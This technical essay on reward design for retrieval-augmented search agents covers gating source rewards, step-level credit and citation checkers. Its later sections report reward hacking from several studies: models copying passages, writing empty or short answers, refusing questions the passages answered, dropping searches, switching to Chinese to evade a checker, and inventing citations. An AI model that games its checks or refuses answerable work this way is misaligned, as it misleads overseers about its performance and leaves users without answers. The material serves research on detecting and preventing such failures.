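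A support reward can favor the worse source, because careful reviews qualify their findings while blog posts often state them flatly. If the agent's only claim is "steroids cure Bell's palsy", citing a blog post that says exactly this gives full support and earns 1.0. The review reports only that corticosteroids improve the chance of recovery, so the judge would probably rate its support as partial, and citing it for the same claim would earn 0.8. The agent could also earn 1.0 by citing the review for a more careful claim, but the reward doesn't favor this over citing the blog post.

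Shao and colleagues score the two properties separately when evaluating reports on disease-causing gene variants. One score measures whether the cited sources support the claims. Another measures whether the cited statements contain the requested kind of evidence, such as laboratory tests on cells from patients. Their training reward includes only a version of the first score.

To reward both, a designer could multiply each claim's support score by an authority score for the snippets it cites. With authority scores of 1.0 for the review and 0.2 for the blog post, the sentence about a cure would score 0.67 if it cited the review and 0.2 if it cited the blog post. A review that the agent retrieved but did not cite would add nothing to the reward.

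## Combining source rewards with the answer reward

GRPO ranks rollouts by a single number, so a designer who scores sources as well as answers has to decide how to combine the two scores. The simplest way is to add them. The designer can also gate the source reward, giving it only when the answer is right, or use the two rewards in separate training stages. Another option is to keep the answer reward unchanged and use the source score to decide which steps of a rollout get the most credit.

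A made-up example shows how much this choice matters. In a group of four rollouts, each attempts the facial palsy question and gets a source reward between 0 and 1.

| Rollout | What the agent does | Answer reward | Source reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answers "corticosteroids" because of an unsigned blog post | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | Answers "corticosteroids" after reading the systematic review | 1 | 0.8 |
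| C | Misreads a large trial of antivirals and answers "aciclovir" | 0 | 0.9 |
| D | Answers "aciclovir" because of a forum post | 0 | 0.1 |

### Adding the two rewards

The total reward is $R = R_{\text{answer}} + w\,R_{\text{source}}$, where $w$ is the weight on the source reward. When $w = 1$, the totals are 1.2, 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.612. The table shows the resulting advantages next to those for other ways of combining the rewards.

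| Rollout | Answer only | Sum, weight 1 | Sum, weight 2 | Gate, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, weak sources | +1.00 | +0.33 | −0.12 | +0.58 |
| B: right, good sources | +1.00 | +1.31 | +1.27 | +1.35 |
| C: wrong, good sources | −1.00 | −0.16 | +0.35 | −0.96 |
| D: wrong, weak sources | −1.00 | −1.47 | −1.50 | −0.96 |

At a weight of 1, the sum ranks both right answers highest and puts B above A, as intended. But it barely discourages C, whose answer is wrong.

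Higher values of $w$ cause worse problems. Above 1.25, C's total is higher than the group mean, so training makes a wrong answer more likely. Above 1/0.7, or about 1.43, C outranks A because C's total, $0.9w$, exceeds A's, $1 + 0.2w$. Above 1.67, A falls below the mean and training discourages a right answer. *GDEPO* (2026) shows mathematically that a correct rollout can get a negative advantage when the total includes other rewards.

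Any weight $w$ below 1 keeps right answers above wrong ones here, since a wrong answer can get at most $w$ and a right one gets at least 1. However, a wrong answer can still have a positive advantage. Suppose one rollout is right, with a source reward of 0.2, and three are wrong, with source rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. With $w = 0.5$, the wrong rollout with the 0.9 source reward has an advantage of +0.09.

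The larger danger builds up over many updates if good source scores are easier to earn than right answers. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analysed a model that can respond in two ways. The easy way always earns the extra reward and earns the main reward with probability $\eta$. The honest way earns the main reward with probability $\eta + (1-\eta)\rho$ and the extra reward with probability $\eta$.

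With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the easy way corresponds to an agent that always finds fine sources but is right only 10% of the time, and the honest way to one that is right 91% of the time but finds fine sources only 10% of the time. If both rewards have a weight of 1, the average total reward is 1.1 for the easy way and 1.01 for the honest way. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of GRPO, which follows the average update, ends up always choosing the easy way, even if the model initially prefers the honest one.

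For any weight $w$, the easy way's average exceeds the honest way's by $(1-\eta)(w-\rho)$, which is positive whenever $w$ is greater than $\rho$. A weight of 0.3 is safe if $\rho$ is 0.9 but too high if $\rho$ is 0.1, as it might be on hard questions. This may help explain why, in the experiments, lowering the weight delayed the collapse without preventing it, and why a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

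Those experiments used mathematics and programming problems, with extra rewards for properties such as brevity. When the rewards were simply added, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 22.0% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 58.1% with a gate. A short answer is much easier to produce than a well-sourced one, so a search agent trained on summed rewards might degrade more slowly or not at all.

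Another option is to normalise each reward within the group before adding them, as *GDPO* (2026) proposes. Ordinary GRPO can hide differences, since rollouts with totals of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as rollouts with totals of 0 and 2. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) trains a search agent with GDPO. In the example group, though, separate normalisation makes the ranking problem worse. The source rewards vary less than the answer rewards, so normalising them increases their influence, and C overtakes A at a weight of about 1.01 instead of 1.43. Li and colleagues found that a similar method collapsed in the same way as the plain sum.

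### Paying the source reward only for right answers

For an answer reward of 0 or 1, a simple gate is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}}\,(1 + w\,R_{\text{source}})$$

At a weight of 1, the four totals are 1.2, 1.8, 0 and 0. B still scores higher than A, and both wrong answers have an advantage of −0.96 regardless of their sources. A wrong answer scores lower than a right one at any positive weight.

Many agents get partial credit for word overlap, so a gate may need to rise gradually with the answer's score. *What Broke & Why* multiplies the extra rewards by $F_1 \cdot \text{sigmoid}(F_1)$, which is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 for an overlap of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match. It describes this gate as the fix that worked for a search agent that had received extra rewards for wrong answers when the rewards were simply added together.

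*HaPRL* (2026), which trains an agent for visual search, uses a stricter gate. It multiplies the answer reward by a score for how well the agent gathered evidence, without adding 1. This saves computation because the judge model scores the search only when the answer is right. But in the example group, the rewards would be 0.2, 0.8, 0 and 0, and A's advantage would be −0.15. The update would discourage A's right answer because another right answer had better sources. With the 1 in the formula, A's advantage in this example stays positive at any weight below 10.

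Gating has a drawback when the agent gets every attempt wrong. If all four answers in the example were wrong, every reward would be 0 and the group would provide no training signal, even though some rollouts found much better documents than others. A plain sum would give advantages of −0.85, +0.85, +1.13 and −1.13. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the source reward's weight, so that reward alone determines the update at full strength, as with WebFilter's small reward for operators. This helps if the source reward is accurate, but it also most strongly reinforces exploiting any errors in it.

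When every answer is right, a gated reward has the same property. The source reward alone decides which right answers the update strengthens.

### Citation rubrics in C-GRPO

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, tested a gate on web search agents. They trained the agents on synthetic questions that link several facts. A language model splits each question into single-fact statements, with blanks for the names the agent has to find. For the facial palsy question, the statements might be "[condition] causes sudden weakness on one side of the face, including the forehead" and "[answer] improves recovery from [condition]".

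A judge model then checks the agent's final response in three steps:

1. It looks for a name to fill each blank in the statement.
2. It checks whether the cited pages support the completed statement.
3. A program checks whether supported statements form a chain from this one to the agent's answer.

The rubric reward is the share of statements that pass all three checks. Rollout B would score 1 if it named Bell's palsy and cited pages supporting both statements. Rollout A would score 0 because it never names the condition. The third check stops the agent from earning credit for a name that fits one statement but is unrelated to its answer. The judge sees at most 20 cited pages, so the agent cannot raise its score by citing hundreds. However, the reward does not depend on who published a page, so a blog post that explained Bell's palsy could pass.

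C-GRPO, their version of GRPO, combines this score with the answer reward:

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{answer}}\,\frac{R_{\text{rubric}}}{\max R_{\text{rubric}}}$$

The maximum is the highest rubric reward in the group. The table averages the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter agent over four web search benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3% |
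| Answer reward only | 28.7% |
| Gated rubrics, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 30.8% |
| Gated rubrics, $\alpha$ = 0.3 | 36.6% |
| Gated rubrics, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 32.4% |
| Gated rubrics, $\alpha$ = 0.3, without the chain check | 31.9% |
| Rubric reward for every rollout | 27.1% |

Giving the rubric reward to every rollout worked worse than using no rubric reward. Zhang and colleagues explain that some wrong rollouts then get positive advantages, especially early in training, when few answers are right and many rollouts exceed the length limit and score 0. The chain check also made a large difference. Without it, the agent learned to find names that satisfied isolated statements.

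The rubrics appear to have changed how the agent worked. On a set of questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents could finish, the agent trained with C-GRPO cited 4.3 pages and satisfied 5.2 of about 10 statements, compared with 3.5 pages and 4.0 statements for the agent trained on the answer reward alone. Since the rubric reward directly rewards citing pages and satisfying statements, the rise in accuracy is the more convincing result.

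But that accuracy gain may depend on the training setup. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the same 30-billion-parameter base model with their own data and search tools in *STAMP*. Their C-GRPO agent averaged 23.6% on three benchmarks, slightly below the 24.1% for plain GRPO. The evidence that gated rubric rewards work better than the answer reward alone is therefore weaker than the evidence that they work better than rubric rewards given to every rollout, although the latter evidence comes from a small model.

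### Partial gates and rewards for failed attempts

Some systems gate only part of the extra reward. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a 3-billion-parameter agent that can search by meaning, search by keyword, or open the full paragraph around a sentence it has found. Its reward is

$$R = R_A + 0.7\,R_R + 0.15\,R_S + 0.15\,R_E$$

$R_A$ is the answer's word overlap with the reference. $R_R$ measures how well the paragraphs the agent opened match those labelled as evidence. $R_S$ is 1 if both kinds of search found labelled evidence, and $R_E$ rewards finishing in fewer turns. $R_E$ counts only when $R_A$ exceeds 0.5, which stops the agent from earning efficiency credit by guessing early. The other rewards have no such condition, so wrong answers can still earn credit for sources.

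A completely wrong answer can therefore earn 0.85 for finding and reading the right paragraphs, but a perfect answer always earns at least 1. A partly correct answer, however, can earn more than a perfect one. An answer with an overlap of 0.3 and perfect evidence earns at least 1.15, more than a perfect answer from memory can earn if the agent uses all its turns.

GRASP scored 0.66 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.56 for the GRPO version of Search-R1. But GRASP also had different search tools, and Gandhi and colleagues did not test the reward terms separately. In a smaller training run, the score fell from 0.631 to 0.484 when they removed the paragraph-reading tool. They also had to remove the reading reward and return whole paragraphs from every search, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward either.

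A reward can also work as the reverse of a gate, applying only when the answer is wrong. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, added 0.1 when the agent answered wrongly in the correct format but had retrieved a passage containing the reference answer. This gives the agent something to learn from when every answer in a group is wrong. Yet average exact match fell in three of their four comparisons, most sharply from 0.389 to 0.340, and rose in the fourth from 0.382 to 0.385. Higher weights made the results worse.

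Jin and colleagues suggest that the answer reward already trains the agent to write good queries. Their result is good evidence against giving wrong answers a consolation reward based on a string match. They did not try rewarding good sources when the answer is right, so we can conclude little about that from their result. Their string match also doesn't check who published a passage or whether the passage supports the answer.

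Training in separate stages delays the source reward until the agent can answer reasonably well. Zhou and colleagues got better results by phasing in the judge's score than by using it from the start. A later stage still needs a gate. If that stage used only the source reward, the example group's advantages would be −0.85, +0.85, +1.13 and −1.13, and the update would strengthen C, a wrong answer, more than any other rollout.

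### Redistributing credit among the steps

If rollout B ran three searches and only two were useful, all of the schemes above would still strengthen the three equally. Step-level credit instead changes how much each search contributes to the update.

Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, introduced one such method, CW-GRPO. A judge model gives each search two marks of 0 or 1. One is for finding new, relevant evidence, and the other is for correct reasoning. A search counts as useful only if it gets both. For search $t$ in a rollout with $N$ searches and advantage $A$, the new advantage is

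$$A_t = A\,N\,c_t$$

The shares $c_t$ add up to 1. In a rollout with a correct answer, the useful searches divide the credit equally. If only the answer reward counted, rollout B's advantage would be +1. Its two useful searches would then get +1.5 each, the useless one would get 0, and the final answer would keep its +1. In a rollout with a wrong answer, every search keeps the same advantage, because the search engine may have caused a search to fail.

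This changes which searches the agent repeats, but not how its rollouts rank. If a rollout with a correct answer contains no useful searches, the formula divides the credit equally among all its searches, so the update reinforces them as much as plain GRPO would. The judge would also probably accept the blog search in rollout A, since the post was new and relevant and the agent understood it correctly.

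On a difficult 400-question test, CW-GRPO raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter agent from 29.88% to 31.38%, a relative gain of 5.0%. It raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter agent from 21.00% to 22.31%, a relative gain of 6.3%. These gains amount to five or six questions, so chance could explain much of them. Both marks seemed to matter for the larger agent, whose accuracy fell to 29.19% without the evidence mark and 28.56% without the reasoning mark.

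STAMP uses citations to find the steps that deserve credit. Xu and colleagues found that 83.5% of steps in right rollouts produced none of the evidence they were looking for, while 7.0% of steps in wrong rollouts did produce some. Their method works as follows:

1. A judge model checks which cited documents support the names and relations in an evidence graph built with the question.
2. Each supported name or relation is worth 0.03, divided equally among the documents that support it.
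3. A program gives each document's credit to the step that first brought up its web address.
4. The program caps each step's credit $c$ at 0.10 and changes its advantage from $A$ to $A\,(1+\text{sign}(A)\,c)$.

Suppose one search in rollout B identifies Bell's palsy and earns 0.03. A later search finds the review, which supplies both the drug and its relation to Bell's palsy, and earns 0.06. Their advantages rise from +1 to +1.03 and +1.06. If a search in rollout C also identified Bell's palsy and the rollout cited the page, that search's advantage would rise from −1 to −0.97. The update would still discourage it, but slightly less. The credit cannot change the sign of a step's advantage, so good citations cannot make the update encourage steps in a wrong rollout. In a group with tied answer rewards, $A$ is 0 and the credit has no effect.

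Adding STAMP to plain GRPO raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 24.1% to 26.7%, and adding it to C-GRPO raised it from 23.6% to 26.0%. Raising the cap from 0.10 to 0.15 changes a step's multiplier by at most 0.05, yet accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 20.9% to 16.3%, below the 18.9% for plain GRPO. Such a large drop from a small change suggests that results vary a lot between training runs, so confirming the gains would take repeated runs.

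Huang and colleagues separated how to calculate credit from where to apply it, two choices that most systems make together. They calculated credit in three ways. The first measures the share of labelled evidence the agent has found. The second counts a piece of evidence only after the agent has found the facts that lead up to it. On the facial palsy question, an agent that had found the review but not yet identified Bell's palsy would get half the credit under the first method and none under the second. The third checks whether any retrieved text contains the reference answer.

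Each kind of credit was applied in two ways. The scalar version multiplies a rollout's credit by 0.25 and adds it to the rollout's answer reward. The local version compares each search with the searches at the same step in other rollouts, then changes the advantage only for the tokens of that search's query. Training with the answer reward alone gave an average F1 of 51.25.

| Credit for | Added to the rollout's reward | Applied to the query |
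|---|---|---|
| Labelled evidence found | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Labelled evidence found, in order | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Reference answer in the retrieved text | 52.66 | 53.51 |

Even the ungated sum helped a little, in contrast to the C-GRPO ablation. This may be because, with evidence labels, an agent can earn credit only by retrieving particular passages. Jin and colleagues rewarded nearly the same event as in the bottom row but saw no benefit.

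Applying credit to the right query seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the credits among rollouts at the same step, the score fell from 54.34 to 52.22 for labelled evidence and from 53.51 to 50.39 for the reference-answer check. The latter score is below that for the answer reward alone.

The best agent found more evidence but did not clearly use it better. On 1,200 separate questions, it retrieved 32.0% of the labelled evidence on average, compared with 27.5% for the other agent. When the two agents found the same share of the evidence, their answers scored about the same. Giving an agent credit for its queries therefore does not replace rewarding it for using what it finds.

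### Multiplying authority by use

Adding separate rewards for authority and use leaves another gap, because the agent can earn one with a good document and the other with a poor one. Multiplying the two scores for each document would close it. The following formula is a construction made here, with no training results behind it:

$$S=\sum_d g_d\,u_d \qquad\qquad R=R_{\text{answer}}\,(1+wS)$$

Here $g_d$ is the authority of document $d$, from 0 to 1, and $u_d$ is the share of the answer that depends on $d$. The shares add up to at most 1, and any remainder comes from the model's memory.

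Two new rollouts might both retrieve the systematic review and the blog post and then answer "corticosteroids", but one relies mostly on the review and the other mostly on the blog.

| | Authority | Use, review rollout | Use, blog rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Blog post | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Separate rewards for authority and use would be the same for both rollouts, because in each the documents' average authority is 0.6 and their total use is 0.9. Multiplying each document's authority by its use and adding the results gives 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 for the review rollout and 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.26 for the blog rollout. With a weight of 0.3 on this source reward and an answer reward of 1, the total rewards are 1.25 and 1.08.

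The product also removes the benefit of retrieving authoritative documents without using them. If the blog rollout retrieved five more systematic reviews and ignored them, its average authority would rise from 0.6 to 0.89, but its product would stay at 0.26.

The formula also has weaknesses. The authority scale has to suit each query, or the agent would lose reward for relying on a textbook page for the diagnosis. Measuring use by removing one document at a time can make the shares add up to more than 1, in which case a program should scale them down. The formula does not measure whether the agent understood the document, so a designer might also multiply by a support score.

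An answer from memory gets no source reward, which could teach the agent to search when it doesn't need to. To address this, *Search-G1* scores how much the model needed to search and, for right answers that followed a search, multiplies that score by the model's reliance on the evidence. Right answers without a search earn credit based on how well the model could answer from memory. A second search adds a penalty.

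### Choosing the weight and what to log

For questions with a checkable answer, the safest starting point is to give the source reward only when the answer is correct, and to give it a modest weight. The C-GRPO results suggest trying weights around 0.3, with 0.1 and 0.5 for comparison. The weight should be lower if the judge is noisy. Li and colleagues' findings are a reason to repeat the comparison for each model size.

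Even with a gate, a partly right answer can earn more than a perfect one. With a weight of 1, an answer with a word overlap of 0.8 and perfect sources earns 1.6, while a perfect answer with no sources earns 1. With a weight of 0.3, the totals are 1.04 and 1, so the partly right answer still earns more, but by much less.

Huang and colleagues describe a check that takes little compute and can rule out bad weights for the source reward before training. They took 3,840 saved rollouts, applied several weights to their scores, and counted how often the source reward changed the order of two rollouts with different answer scores. This happened in 0.6% to 1.5% of pairs with a weight of 0.25 and in 2.0% to 3.9% with a weight of 1, depending on how they calculated the source credit. The check is only a starting point, because saved rollouts cannot show what the agent will do once it has learned to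 pursue the new reward.

Lowering the source reward's weight does not help in groups with tied answer rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight out. In the same sample, 332 of 768 groups were tied. A designer can skip the division, as Dr. GRPO does, so that a smaller weight produces a smaller update. A designer can also ignore the source reward in tied groups. When Huang and colleagues left out their best form of local credit in those groups, average F1 fell by only 0.32.

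During training, the total reward is a poor guide. Gandhi and colleagues report that GRASP's total rose from about 0.26 to 1.22, but a total cannot show which part improved. It is more useful to log:

- accuracy on questions outside the training set
- each reward separately, with source rewards split between right and wrong answers
- the share of wrong answers with positive advantages and of right answers with negative ones
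- the share of groups in which the source reward alone determined the advantages
- the number of searches and the length of each rollout
- the authority and use scores for each document, as well as their product

In the failures that Li and colleagues studied, the extra reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. If a search agent's log shows the same pattern, the designer should return to a checkpoint saved before accuracy began to fall and read the rollouts with the highest source rewards.

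## How models earn use and citation rewards without grounding

Most rewards for using or citing sources score the model's text, usually with a checker that compares it with the retrieved passages. A model can raise this score by copying the passages, writing less, or presenting what it already knew as something it found. In the experiments below, the obvious remedies often replaced one of these shortcuts with another.

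### Copying the passages

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write long answers from supplied passages, without searching. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support, according to a 7-billion-parameter checker. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was right.

They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fall in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages. They call every other sentence authored. Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_a$ are authored, and the checker accepts a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and $s_a$ of the authored ones. With $\rho = n_c/n$ as the share copied, the reward is

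$$R=\frac{n_c s_c+n_a s_a}{n}=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than sentences the model writes itself, the reward rises linearly with the share of copied sentences, even though the model's own sentences have not become more reliable.

On ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. At these rates, the expected reward is 0.85 for an answer with no copied sentences, 0.90 if half are copied, and 0.96 if all are.

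The checker is mostly right about this. In a separate set of 131,087 sentences with human labels, 12.2% of authored sentences contained errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. Copying does make an answer more faithful to its passages, but it doesn't show whether the model can draw a correct conclusion from them.

GRPO does little to counter this because every sentence in an answer gets the same advantage. Pham and colleagues calculated which sentences GRPO would reinforce in samples from untrained models. Excluding answers with zero advantage, GRPO would reinforce 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the well-supported authored ones.

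They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward. The table shows results on ASQA, as percentages except for the word counts. A sentence is "empty" if the question alone supports it. Exact match is the share of the reference's short answers that appear in the model's answer.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
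| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Under plain GRPO, the reward reached 98.9 while the answers got worse. Answers became shorter within the first quarter of training, and the share of copied text passed 70% by the halfway point. By the end, 81% of answers contained no sentence of the model's own. Copying alone probably can't explain the reward, since a fully copied answer would average only about 96 at the original rates. The shorter answers probably account for the rest, because an answer with one safe sentence scores 100%.

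Llama-3.1-8B had the same problem. Its reward reached 99.8 as it learned to write sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released.", which the checker accepts but which contain no useful information. Exact match fell to 0.5%. Copied text also fell, from 45.5% to 4.6%, so a log of copying would not have revealed the problem.

### Why the penalties led to refusals

With the KL penalty, which limits drift from the starting model, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and emptier. A stronger penalty would not fix this. In theory, the best policy under a penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$, up to a constant, where $R$ is the answer's reward. At the $\beta$ of 0.04 that Pham and colleagues used, a reward advantage of 0.25 multiplies an answer's probability relative to a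 rival's by about 520. Raising $\beta$ to 0.4 would cut that factor to 1.9, whether the higher reward came from better grounding or from a shortcut.

The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the share of copied text from the reward. Pham and colleagues set its weight to the difference between $s_c$ and $s_a$ on the training questions, 0.071 for this model, so that copying a sentence would earn no more reward than writing one. The model stopped copying and began refusing to answer. A sentence such as "the passages do not contain the answer" contains no copied text, and the checker apparently often accepts it. Across all the models they trained with this penalty, 47.2% of refusals were on questions that the passages answered at least in part.

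Even with both penalties, any sentence that the checker cannot reject still earns full reward. If a search agent's reward depended on a correct answer, the agent would gain less from refusing, but it could still earn the reward by copying a passage that contains the right answer.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues' own remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), gives credit only to sentences that pass three tests:

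1. The sentence is not copied.
2. The question alone does not support it.
3. The passages do support it.

A sentence that fails any test gets zero. Otherwise its credit depends on $p$, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

$$\phi(p)=\max\left\{0,\ 1-\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right\}$$

The credit is 0 when $p$ is 0.5 or less, 0.85 when $p$ is 0.9, and 1 when the checker is certain. ASC then gives each sentence its own advantage by comparing it with all the sentences in the answers sampled for that question.

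Suppose, for simplicity, that one answer to the facial palsy question supplies all the sentences in the group.

| Sentence | Result of the tests | Credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence copied from the systematic review | Copied | 0 | −0.58 |
| "One side of the woman's face is drooping." | The question alone supports it | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Steroids started now improve her chance of full recovery." | Passes, with $p$ = 0.9 | 0.85 | +1.73 |
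| "Antivirals alone work just as well." | The passages do not support it | 0 | −0.58 |

The original reward would give this answer 0.75, and GRPO would raise or lower the probability of all four sentences together. With ASC, a sentence that fails a test always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative whenever any other sentence earns credit.

Pham and colleagues tested ASC on four models and five question sets, three of which they had not used in training. The table gives Qwen3.5-9B's averages over the five sets. The sentence reward scores each sentence separately for support but omits the first two tests.

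| Training | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied text | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty has the lowest error rate because the model writes so little. ASC lowered the error rate while adding supported sentences for every model on every set of questions. At the median, errors fell by 38% and supported authored sentences rose by 46%.

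The true error rates are probably higher than these, because the judge counts a sentence as wrong only when it is almost certain of the error. Human readers also found an improvement. They labelled 250 sentences from Llama-3.1-8B before training and 250 after ASC, and the unsupported share fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

Each part of the method seems to matter. Without the copy test, copied text rose from 22.2% to 33.3%. Without the test for empty sentences, the error rate on ExpertQA, one of the unseen sets, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. Giving each whole answer a single advantage raised the error rate on four of the five sets.

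ASC requires one extra checker call for each authored sentence. It also makes the model refuse too rarely. On questions where the untrained model had rightly declined, ASC usually produced an answer, and a judge preferred ASC's response in only 32.3% of comparisons. Although ASC improved grounding, two judge models rated its answers overall about as highly as the untrained model's.

The copy test compares only wording, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. Pham and colleagues found no general shift towards close paraphrases, but longer training could produce one. Someone designing a medical search agent may also want some copying, because the safest way to report a dose is often to repeat the guideline exactly. ASC gives no credit for that.

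### A checker that gives no signal

A checker can also fail by giving nearly every claim the same label. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained a medical search agent with four different checkers. Each one splits the agent's answer into claims and labels every claim as supported by the retrieved evidence, contradicted by it, or neutral. The reward is

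$$R=r_{\text{base}}\,(1+\phi)+P$$

A supported claim scores +1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5. The program multiplies each score by the checker's confidence and averages over the claims to get $\phi$. $P$ is a penalty for a missing or very short answer.

One checker took the most probable label from an 8-billion-parameter medical language model. It labelled 97–99% of claims neutral, so $\phi$ was close to 0 for every rollout and the checker had almost no effect on training. This failure doesn't raise the reward. In a log, the support rate stays near zero while the rest of the reward behaves normally.

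Ji and colleagues traced the problem to three causes by fixing them one after another:

- The program cut the evidence off after 256 tokens, which left only a sentence or two of each passage. Raising the limit to 768 tokens took the support rate from 0% to 35.7%.
- Splitting the answer by sentences produced claims that combined several facts. Using GPT-4o-mini to separate them raised the rate to 37.5%.
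- The model's probabilities still leaned towards neutral. Using GPT-4o-mini to label the claims as well raised the rate to between 65.6% and 77.5%.

A much smaller classifier, trained on pairs of clinical statements, avoided the problem without any of these fixes and labelled 54.0% of claims as supported. Accuracy on a standard test would not have predicted this difference. The classifier scored 84.1% on such a test, and the medical language model had scored 81.2% in earlier work after further training for the task. It's safer to run a checker on a few hundred of the agent's own rollouts before training and count how often it gives each label than to rely on test accuracy.

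### A strong checker and a chain of shortcuts

With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the agent did get a signal and learned to exploit it. The $\phi$ term is an average over claims, so a long answer has more chances to lose reward. An answer with one supported claim gets double its base reward, but an answer with five supported claims and one contradicted claim gets only 1.58 times its base reward, although the second answer tells the patient much more.

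Each countermeasure led to another shortcut.

| Setup | What the agent did | What Ji and colleagues added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini checker | Average length fell from 394 to 130 characters | A penalty of 0.3 for answers under 50 characters and 0.5 for missing answer markers |
| With the penalty | Length recovered to 216 characters, but 98% of rollouts ran no search | A bonus of 0.1 for searching |
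| With the search bonus | 96.6% of rollouts searched, but length fell again, to 141 characters | Limits on searches, checks and turns, set by the question's difficulty |
| With the limits | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese | An instruction to answer in English |

The training questions were all in English, but the agent switched to Chinese. Ji and colleagues think this happened because the checker, whose prompt was written for English, was less likely to find contradictions in Chinese text. Retraining with the instruction to answer in English removed the Chinese answers.

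In the log of a run without countermeasures, the checker's reward levelled off at about step 50. Answers shortened at about step 60, searches dropped at about step 110, and text in other languages appeared at about step 140. A designer who watched only the checker's reward would have missed these later problems.

This reward already multiplies the checker's score by a base reward, much like the gates recommended for source rewards, but the base reward was a weak gate. It gives a weight of 0.58 to exact match, 0.25 to word overlap and 0.17 to length, with full marks for length from 80 characters. Exact match is almost impossible when the reference answer is a long paragraph. An answer of at least 80 characters with a word overlap of 0.2 therefore gets a base reward of about 0.22, more than three quarters of it from length, so the checker's score was mostly multiplying a reward for length.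 A gate based on a judge's decision about correctness might have prevented some of the shortcuts.

Ji and colleagues compared the checkers on 1,479 questions from four medical tests. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to the reference.

| Checker used in training | BERTScore | Word overlap | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.538 | 0.191 | not measured |
| Medical language model, nearly all neutral | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0%, or 80.1% by GPT-4o-mini |
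| Small classifier | 0.600 | 0.215 | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini splits claims, medical model labels them | 0.565 | 0.186 | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.591 | 0.184 | 86.1% |

They conclude that a moderate signal trains better answers than a strong one. The table gives little support for this, because the checker with almost no signal did practically as well as the classifier. The first row of the pair also shows how much the support rate depends on the evaluator.

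The other runs suggest the differences are mostly noise. Setting the weight of the checker's score to zero gave a BERTScore of 0.576. Using the checker that labelled nearly everything neutral should have had the same effect, but it gave 0.599. That gap is larger than the one between the classifier and GPT-4o-mini. Halving the weight of the classifier's score lowered the result from 0.600 to 0.531, and doubling it lowered the result to 0.545. Each figure comes from a single training run.

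A high support rate also doesn't always lead to shortcuts. When Ji and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the same small classifier, the classifier labelled 85.3% of claims as supported, but the model used none of these shortcuts. The shortcuts are the more reliable finding, because changes such as a switch to Chinese in 64.4% of answers are too large to be chance.

Fixing the reward for GPT-4o-mini took four changes and repeated training runs. The resulting BERTScore was 0.601, the same as with the classifier, which needed no such fixes. When the weight was halved instead, GPT-4o-mini still accepted 74.3% of claims and the BERTScore fell to 0.547.

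### Presenting memory as retrieved evidence

A model can also invent a source. Naboulsi (2026) found in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that asking for citations sharply increased invented references in post-trained models, although the study could not establish that rewards were the cause. A program can catch invented references by checking identifiers, as DR Tulu's does. It is harder to catch an agent that retrieves real documents and then cites them for claims they do not contain.

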